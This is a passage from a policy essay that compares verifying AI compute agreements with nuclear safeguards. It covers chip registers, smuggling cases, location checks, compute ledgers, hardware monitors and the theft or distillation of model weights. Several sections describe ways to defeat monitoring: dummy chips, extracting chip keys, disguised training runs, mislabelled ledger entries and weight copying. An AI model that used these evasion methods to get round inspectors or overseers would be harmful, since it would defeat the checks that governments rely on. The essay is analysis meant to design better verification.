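If plutonium behaved like this, a significant quantity of 8 kg would fall to 1.3 kg after a year and to about 220 grams after two. Apart from design improvements, mostly in the first years, a bomb needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1945.

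Regulators are also tempted to raise the computation threshold. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models exceed any fixed threshold. Raising it keeps the paperwork manageable but exempts models that would have counted as dangerous when the threshold was set.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. Outside estimates of the training compute had usually been too high. An agency that set its limit at 10²⁶ would therefore have missed some frontier models that a well-known company made openly, and it would not have learned this from published estimates.

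Kaplan also wrote that computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and more chips to run the finished model for many users. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most hardware. A hidden project with 900 chips might match what 32,000 chips could do two years earlier, but by then a company with 500,000 chips would be far ahead of it. The hidden project would also need to know the new methods, which companies try to keep secret.

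Whether that lead makes anyone safer depends on the purpose of the agreement. If two governments want to check that neither is racing ahead, they can count the largest stocks and ignore a few thousand missing chips. If they want to prevent everyone from getting a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, it doesn't help that others have better models. The limit would then have to fall about sixfold a year, and inspectors would have to account for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Nuclear safeguards have the second aim, because a crude bomb is just as deadly after better ones have been built.

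### Building the register

A register would give each chip a serial number at the factory. The manufacturer would report how many chips it made, the designer would report who bought them, and every later owner would report any resale and the data center where the chip was running. The agency could then match each shipment with a receipt, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. It would also have to weight the count by speed, because Nvidia's newest chips are more than twice as fast as an H100. The IAEA does something similar when it counts material in effective kilograms.

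Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Graphics cards for video games can also train models, though less efficiently, and there are far too many of them to register. Scher and Thiergart would exclude them, along with data centers that have only a few AI chips. American export controls already exclude less powerful chips in a similar way.

Owners would next declare their data centers, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them, because they need no new technology. Inspectors could test a random sample of the chips. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips but replaced 5,400 with dummies. Inspectors who test 54 chips at random have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. If only 900 have been replaced, they need to test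 about 330 for the same chance. Unlike with plutonium, inspectors would not have to worry about an owner taking a little from every item.

Broken chips would be the closest equivalent to material unaccounted for (MUF). If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center fail each year, the owner writes off 5,000, which is close to the number that a forbidden training run would need after a year of improvements in algorithms. An owner could divert working chips by reporting them as broken, so inspectors would have to collect the failed chips or watch the owner destroy them.

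The opening inventory would be the weakest part. Manufacturers sold millions of chips before any register existed, and their records show the first buyer but may not show where a server went next. Laboratory tests on plutonium exposed North Korea's false opening declaration, but a chip emits no radiation and leaves no particles to test. If an owner omits 10,000 chips from the first declaration and keeps them at an undeclared site, inspections of the declared sites will not reveal them.

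Part of this problem would shrink with time, because chips wear out and fall behind newer ones within several years. By comparison, half of a stock of plutonium-239, the main isotope in plutonium bombs, remains after 24,000 years. But each improvement in algorithms makes old chips more useful. A hidden stock of chips from 2024 would be of little use for keeping up with the leading companies, but its owner could reach a fixed level of AI capability more easily every year until the chips failed.

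### Smuggled servers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. To comply, sellers have to know where their servers end up. The controls have therefore been an unplanned trial of a chip register, and the results are not encouraging.

The biggest known case involves Super Micro's servers. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. Prosecutors allege the company had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers for the manufacturer's auditors to inspect. They later prepared some of the same dummies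 for inspectors from the US Commerce Department, and surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial number labels.

Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call the group's "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges, and the company is not a defendant.

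At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips, nearly twice the 5,400 in the table. If the allegation is true, one group took less than a month to move enough hardware for a serious violation.

The other cases are smaller, but they show how many ways there are to falsify a sales record:

- In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips (the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The supposed buyer was a real estate company that had never completed a sale of real estate, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).
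- In Houston, EconoTimes reports, a warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's labels and replaced them with those of a brand that did not exist.
- Three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.
- Federal agents arrested a California company owner over more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

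In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China. Those servers would normally hold 592 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so together they would have more computing power than the 900 chips that the calculation gives after two years.

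*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of AI chips to China "indisputable" but its total volume unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

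The dummy servers are the clearest warning for an international inspectorate, but they are also the easiest trick to defeat. An inspector could switch on a few servers at random and run a test program on them. Sellers, brokers and buyers who agree on the same false paperwork would be much harder to deal with, because matching shipments with receipts works only if at least one side reports honestly. Under an international agreement, the government itself might be organizing the fraud.

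### Checking where a chip is

A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with its own secret cryptographic key and send it back, and the server would time the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by cable. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up, so a distant chip could not appear to be nearby. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

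This works only as long as the key stays in the chip. Scher and Thiergart call key theft the main security problem, because someone who extracted a key could answer remote checks from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in China. Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as it reveals tampering. IAEA seals work on the same principle. But an inspector has to examine a seal to see whether it is broken, so remote checks would still require occasional visits.

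A chip's failure to respond is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, in storage, in another country, or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for good security reasons. The check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but cannot locate a missing one.

CSET compared the timing method with physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections and other ways of checking location. It favors timing, with inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, and considers the cost feasible but not trivial. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, though it thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales, which would effectively create a register. Because it would serve American export controls,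 China would have no reason to trust it, so an IAEA for AI would need its own servers and records.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism, and could choose among options that include location checks and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the owner can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this, since the defendants allegedly prepared their dummies before a government inspection. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

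The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. The private remark is believable because timing a signed message relies on known physics, but it doesn't show how well the method would resist a government trying to extract the keys.

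### Hidden data centers

Inspectors who could not track the chips would have to look for the data centers that house them. A 45-megawatt data center needs a large power connection and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Ansari adds that infrared images can show waste heat, and that inspectors can roughly estimate how much computing a known site is doing from its electricity use. These methods suit today's largest data centers, which would be very hard to disguise.

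They become much less useful as the threshold falls. After two years of sixfold progress, the 900 chips in the table would draw about 1.3 megawatts, no more than a large office building uses. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Even at a large site, electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

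A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, complete a large run together. They conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers, and that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Putting tracking first is sensible for chips that have not yet left the factory, but if chips are already missing from the records, inspectors may have only satellites and intelligence tips to find them, as they did for Iraq's calutrons.

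### Chips that change users

American export policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. By August 2026 the government had also relaxed its limits on sales to China, though illegal exports continued (Dent 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

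In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tightened them again. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies that meet certain reporting requirements are exempt. The United States can tighten these controls alone because the chips depend on American technology, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed many governments to agree before it could tighten its rules.

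The same rule covers companies that use chips without importing them. A Chinese company, for example, can rent computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centers. The office calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the limit.

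That is a strict limit, somewhat below the 900 chips that the threshold calculation reaches after two years. But a chip register could not enforce it. A rented chip in Malaysia has a genuine serial number and an accurate sales record, and it passes every location check. Inspectors would need records of its workloads to find out who was using it and for what.

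## Measuring what AI chips are used for

A company can use the same chips to train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and can switch between these uses without moving the chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company as dividing one stock of computing power among research into more capable models, safety research and serving customers. A chip register would show the size of that stock but not how the company divides it.

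Nuclear accountancy mostly deals with material that lasts. If inspectors miss a visit, they can come back and weigh the plutonium. In North Korea's case, laboratory tests showed when operators had separated plutonium as much as three years earlier. But nothing in an AI chip shows what it was used for in the past. The main lasting product of a training run is a file, which the owner can keep somewhere else. Inspectors therefore need records made while the chips were running.

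### Accounts in chip-hours

The basic unit of such records is the chip-hour, one AI chip running for one hour. Inspectors who know how many chips a company has can draw up a balance:

chips available × hours = recorded chip-hours + idle time + remainder

Suppose a company has a million chips and accounts for their use every two weeks, or 336 hours. Each balance must cover 336 million chip-hours. If the company's logs cover 305 million and the chips were idle for another 24 million, then 7 million, or about 2%, are unaccounted for. Faulty logging could explain that. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would occupy 32,000 chips for 90 days, takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a gap of this size in ten consecutive balances would add up to enough for such a run.

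The remainder resembles material unaccounted for (MUF) but is harder to investigate. The operator of the Tokai fuel plant could eventually take its gloveboxes apart and find the missing plutonium. Inspectors cannot remeasure last month's computing, so they can resolve a remainder only with a second set of records.

The balance also doesn't measure what computing is used for, so the remainder is still zero if a company logs a forbidden training run as customer service. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore asks auditors to check both that the computing they can see matches what the company claims and that there is no other computing they cannot see. The IAEA does the same when it checks whether a declaration is correct and complete.

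A chip-hour is also a less uniform unit than a gram of plutonium. The 69 million figure assumes that the chips run at 40% of their top speed. A company whose engineers got them to 50% would need only about 56 million chip-hours.

### Dean and Larsen's company ledgers

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Pacing means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposed a detailed way for companies to show that they were pacing. Each company would keep a ledger of every job its chips run and publish regular summaries checked by an outside auditor.

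Each entry in the ledger would give the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the company would also record who owned it and which code and data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify the agent and list any further jobs that this one started. For an inference job, which runs a finished model, the entry would identify the model and the customer or employee using it. It would include a transcript unless the company had agreed not to keep one.

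The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate idle time from spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. People and AI models would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. Work that helps both capability and safety would count as capabilities work.

This sorting is the weakest part of the proposal, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. A laboratory can identify plutonium without knowing what its owner intends to do with it. But auditors of research code would have to watch lawful work and guess at its purpose, which the American consultants of 1946 wanted to spare nuclear inspectors from doing.

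The company might publish its summary every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor had not resolved. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing in that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. If a hundredth did, the chance would be 26%. Readers would still have to recognize the misclassified project from its description.

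The table shows Dean and Larsen's invented example of a company before and after it slows down.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

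Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the summaries in documents where false statements carry a penalty, eventually in their financial reports. This penalty should make executives check the figures. It would work less well between governments, since a government could order a company to falsify its ledger and then decline to prosecute.

### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their scheme would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. How much a 6% error matters depends on the total it is a share of.

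If the 6% error applies to all its computing, a company with a million chips could misreport the equivalent of 60,000 chips running all the time. Those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days, or seven such runs in a year. If the error applies only to the computing the company devotes to capabilities work, which might occupy 200,000 chips after a slowdown, it is equivalent to 12,000 chips. They would need about eight months for one run.

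A million chips provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and the run needs only 69 million. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the company's computing to within about 0.8% to rule out even one such run in a year. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

A rule about how a company divides its chips is much easier to check. Suppose the company reports that 15% of its computing goes to capabilities work, and the true figure could be as much as six percentage points higher. Even 21% would be far below the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example. The accounts could therefore show that a company had slowed down a great deal, which is what Dean and Larsen want them for, but not that it had never trained a particular forbidden model.

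### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Company ledgers are only as reliable as the checks on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for checks that could work even against a government determined to cheat. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

This framework adapts one the IAEA uses. Inspectors must establish that the declared jobs took place, that those jobs followed the rules, that declared data centers ran no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centers. The system is about as reliable as the weakest of these checks, because a cheating government would choose to get around that one.

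Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These need no new technology, so governments could set them up soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a company would struggle to hide a similar project from its own staff. But a violator could pick a small, loyal team, and companies will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

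The other three layers use trusted features inside the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors that measure things such as electric power. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified with these layers, but wrote that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against a serious attack. Until that changes, they expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers.

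### Trusted chips

A chip can keep its own records if its owner cannot change the software that makes them. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could record each job and sign the record with a secret key. These signed records would give inspectors the most direct view of what the chip computed. Developers have already released a limited version of such records.

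Relying on the chips' own security features is risky because the country under inspection might have designed or made the chips, and because existing features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. They consider separate monitoring devices easier to secure because securing them doesn't require sacrificing the AI chip's speed.

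### Network monitoring and repeated calculations

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly. A network tap copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should produce. Technicians could add simple taps to existing data centers, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips before taps could capture all the traffic between individual chips. Inspectors would also learn little from encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

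Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The company would hand over the code, data and intermediate results of a training run, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen segments on chips they trusted. If they got approximately the same results, the company probably did what it declared. Repeating a small sample takes much less computing than repeating the whole run, but researchers still need better tests for data designed to deceive the check. A successful repetition also doesn't show that the company's other chips were idle. To check that, inspectors need taps or sensors that cover the whole data center.

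*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines these methods, using taps to collect the traffic and a separate, guarded set of computers to repeat the calculations. Neither side has to trust any digital part of the system, because the computers check each other and both sides can inspect the simple analog components. The system is still a plan, though engineers could build the equipment soon.

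Cryptography might eventually replace some of the repeated calculations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) described FlashProve, a system that uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. A company first commits to a particular model, and can then prove that a given answer came from that model. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify pacing rules. But a proof about one answer does not account for the rest of a company's chips, so inspectors would still need the chip-hour balance.

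### Measuring electric current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training models or running finished ones. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, which fits around a cable and measures the current in it.

Kimpson built a program that learned the pattern of the current during permitted work, here idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It needed no examples of forbidden work. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

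One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if a million chips behaved this way, inspectors would receive more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of chips at the same time, but nobody has shown how well that would work in a full data center. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupted, the program can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

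Kimpson's test suits a complete ban on training better than a limit, because the permitted work did not include any training. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, checking that chips run only permitted, finished models could support a global pause. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder but would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into the easier task.

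### How ready the methods are

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and audit whether they are capabilities research. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites.

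These views differ less than they seem to. Auditors could soon start checking the largest computing jobs at a company that opened its records to them. In a country that wanted to deceive them, they would have much less evidence without reliable devices, and what they could verify most reliably is that a data center is switched off.

Detection might also be too slow. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that even several days might be too slow for AI, if AI systems were by then improving themselves very quickly. A public summary every two weeks would not meet that standard. Continuous sensors might, but only if inspectors could also tell real alarms from false ones quickly enough.

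### What an inspector could learn

West German companies in the 1960s feared that inspectors would pick up hints about their nuclear technology. An AI company has more to fear, because its most valuable products are files that an inspector could copy in full. Its ledger would list the data and code used in its research, and might include customers' private conversations. If an army or intelligence service used the same data center, the records could reveal what it was working on.

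Most designs therefore keep the records from the inspectors and give them only the result of a test. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the inspectors would supply and guard a small group of computers in a room that the company or its government controlled. The computers would check the owner's data against the rules, and the owner would monitor every way data could leave the room, including cables, radio signals and visitors' storage devices. The only output might be the word "pass" or "fail," which is too little data to contain a stolen model. The Karlsruhe plan for reprocessing plants protected industrial secrets in a similar way.

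The UK AI Security Institute tried parts of this with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety tests. The pilot used existing chip features that let only an approved program decrypt the data. The participants were cooperating, however, and the same features would be less reliable between rival governments.

Owners also have to worry that the monitoring devices could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides examine, and taking random samples of the devices apart. Even a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

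Strict confidentiality makes a failed test harder to interpret, because inspectors who learn only that the test failed cannot tell a broken sensor from a violation. To find out, they need to see more of what the owner wants to hide. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on how much more the owner must reveal at each stage of an inquiry, which continues until it has established either a technical error or bad faith. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. Such a procedure would have helped in the dispute over the gloveboxes at Tokai.

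Military computing is the hardest case, since a government may refuse to let any monitoring device into the building. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions, which would have required intrusive inspection. Governments could likewise exempt military data centers from an AI agreement, but then nobody could rule out forbidden training inside them. INFCIRC/153 has a similar gap for submarine fuel, which went unused for a long time, but the United States and China would probably use an exemption for military data centers from the start.

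### The American and Chinese view

Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on the problem together. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, whose twelve authors include Americans and Chinese. They think verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

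Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, then examine how to turn general goals into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The methods vary in maturity, and the paper does not present any of them as ready for a treaty. It says that finding practical arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the technology so that both trust it, which matters because neither is likely to accept monitoring devices that the other has designed alone.

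The US and Chinese governments are discussing a much simpler system, in which they would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they proposed it in September.

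## Counting model weights

An agency could try to account for the weights of finished AI models instead of chips. Weights resemble plutonium more closely than chips do, because they are what makes a model dangerous. Nobody can run a model without its weights, and anyone who has them can run and retrain it without help from the company that made it.

Making the weights also takes a large data center. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Franzen reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations if each chip did the work of two to two and a half H100s. Someone who obtained the finished file would not need to train the model, just as a country that obtained separated plutonium would not need a reactor or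 a reprocessing plant. The strategy by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, one of several in Hatz's review, therefore includes securing weights as well as chips.

### Why the accounts would always balance

Material accountancy cannot reveal the theft of a model's weights if the thief copies the file, because the company still has the original. Large 4's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

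Better instruments would not help, because copying weights leaves no missing amount to measure. Recovering 8 kg of stolen plutonium takes it away from the thief, but police who recover a stolen drive cannot tell how many copies of the weights the thief made first. A company could give inspectors a correct list of where it keeps its weights, but they could never verify that the list was complete.

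AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) includes this difference in a wider objection to nuclear-style controls. People can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies profit from spreading their models widely. The article also applies the objection to chips, but the objection is much stronger for weights, because each additional chip has to be made in a factory.

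### Publication, theft and training on outputs

Weights most often spread because their developer publishes them, which makes the model "open-weight". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others. A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

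Theft has the same effect without the developer's consent. One careless or disloyal recipient may be enough. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

A model's abilities can also spread while its weights stay where they are. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most produced with its R1 model. At perhaps 10 kilobytes each, the examples would fill 8 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of R1's weights. DeepSeek used its own model, but a customer can collect answers from a competitor's model the same way until the competitor notices.

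According to The Decoder, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder thinks the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation, but a model trained without copying could have the same weakness. Distillation is hard to prove from the finished model because its weights differ from the original's. It also weakens limits on training compute, because developers can use it to stay below a threshold. Ansari points out that no regulator can independently check whether they have done so.

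### Open models in late 2026

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on December 1. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The leading Chinese open models include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion parameters, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Amazon (2026) compared these four with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed in two of Amazon's own tests.

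| Model | Weights | Software engineering | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 65% | 21% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 59% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 44% | 10% |
| Large 4 (Mistral) | Open | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 85% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 81% | 45% |

Amazon chose these tests and its own model ranked first among the open models, so that ranking deserves some caution. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78% and beat all three closed models. The open models are furthest behind on very long tasks, which matter most for using AI as an independent worker or hacker.

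Estimates of the lag run from about three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average of four months between January and May 2026. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 of them and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

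The gap also changes with each release. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, three fewer than the best closed model, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December the model was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Epoch's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

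### Fingerprints and registers

One way to address the copying problem is to register models and identify them by a digital fingerprint. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Identical files give the same code, and constructing a different file that matches it is practically impossible. A company could give an agency the code without revealing the weights, so a register would expose fewer secrets than most IAEA inspections.

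But changing a single parameter changes the whole code. People routinely round weights to make a model smaller, or retrain a model slightly for a new task, and after either step a stolen copy's code would no longer match the original's. Developers can make more durable fingerprints by training a model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. These answers may survive small changes to the weights, but a thief who knows about them can try to remove them with more training. Gomes lists fingerprints and registers among the defenses against copying, but warns that tracing where a model's output came from cannot prevent misuse.

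A fingerprint can identify a copy that inspectors have already found, but it can't help them find others. It would be more useful for checking what runs in a declared data center. Inspectors could require the chips there to run only files with registered fingerprints. An altered copy would fail the check because its fingerprint would not be registered. This works only on chips that the agency monitors.

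### Guarding the weights

Another reply is to guard weights well enough that nobody can copy them. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable governments even when they make the theft a top priority. An agency could require a higher level for more dangerous models and send inspectors to test the defenses.

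Large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to steal. If a data center could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly three years to extract a terabyte over the network. Such a limit would suit a model that a company uses only for its own research, but it would be much harder to apply to a popular service. If 100 million people each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, their answers total a terabyte a day, and a thief with control of the system could hide the weights among them. Gomes also lists chips that decrypt weights only inside a protected area, though such protections have had many flaws.

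Guards protect model weights from outsiders, while nuclear safeguards are meant to detect cheating by the owner's own government. A government could order a company to hand over a copy, and no lock would be broken or alarm set off. Guards would not stop distillation either, because it trains another model on answers obtained through the service the company sells.

### Restrictions before release

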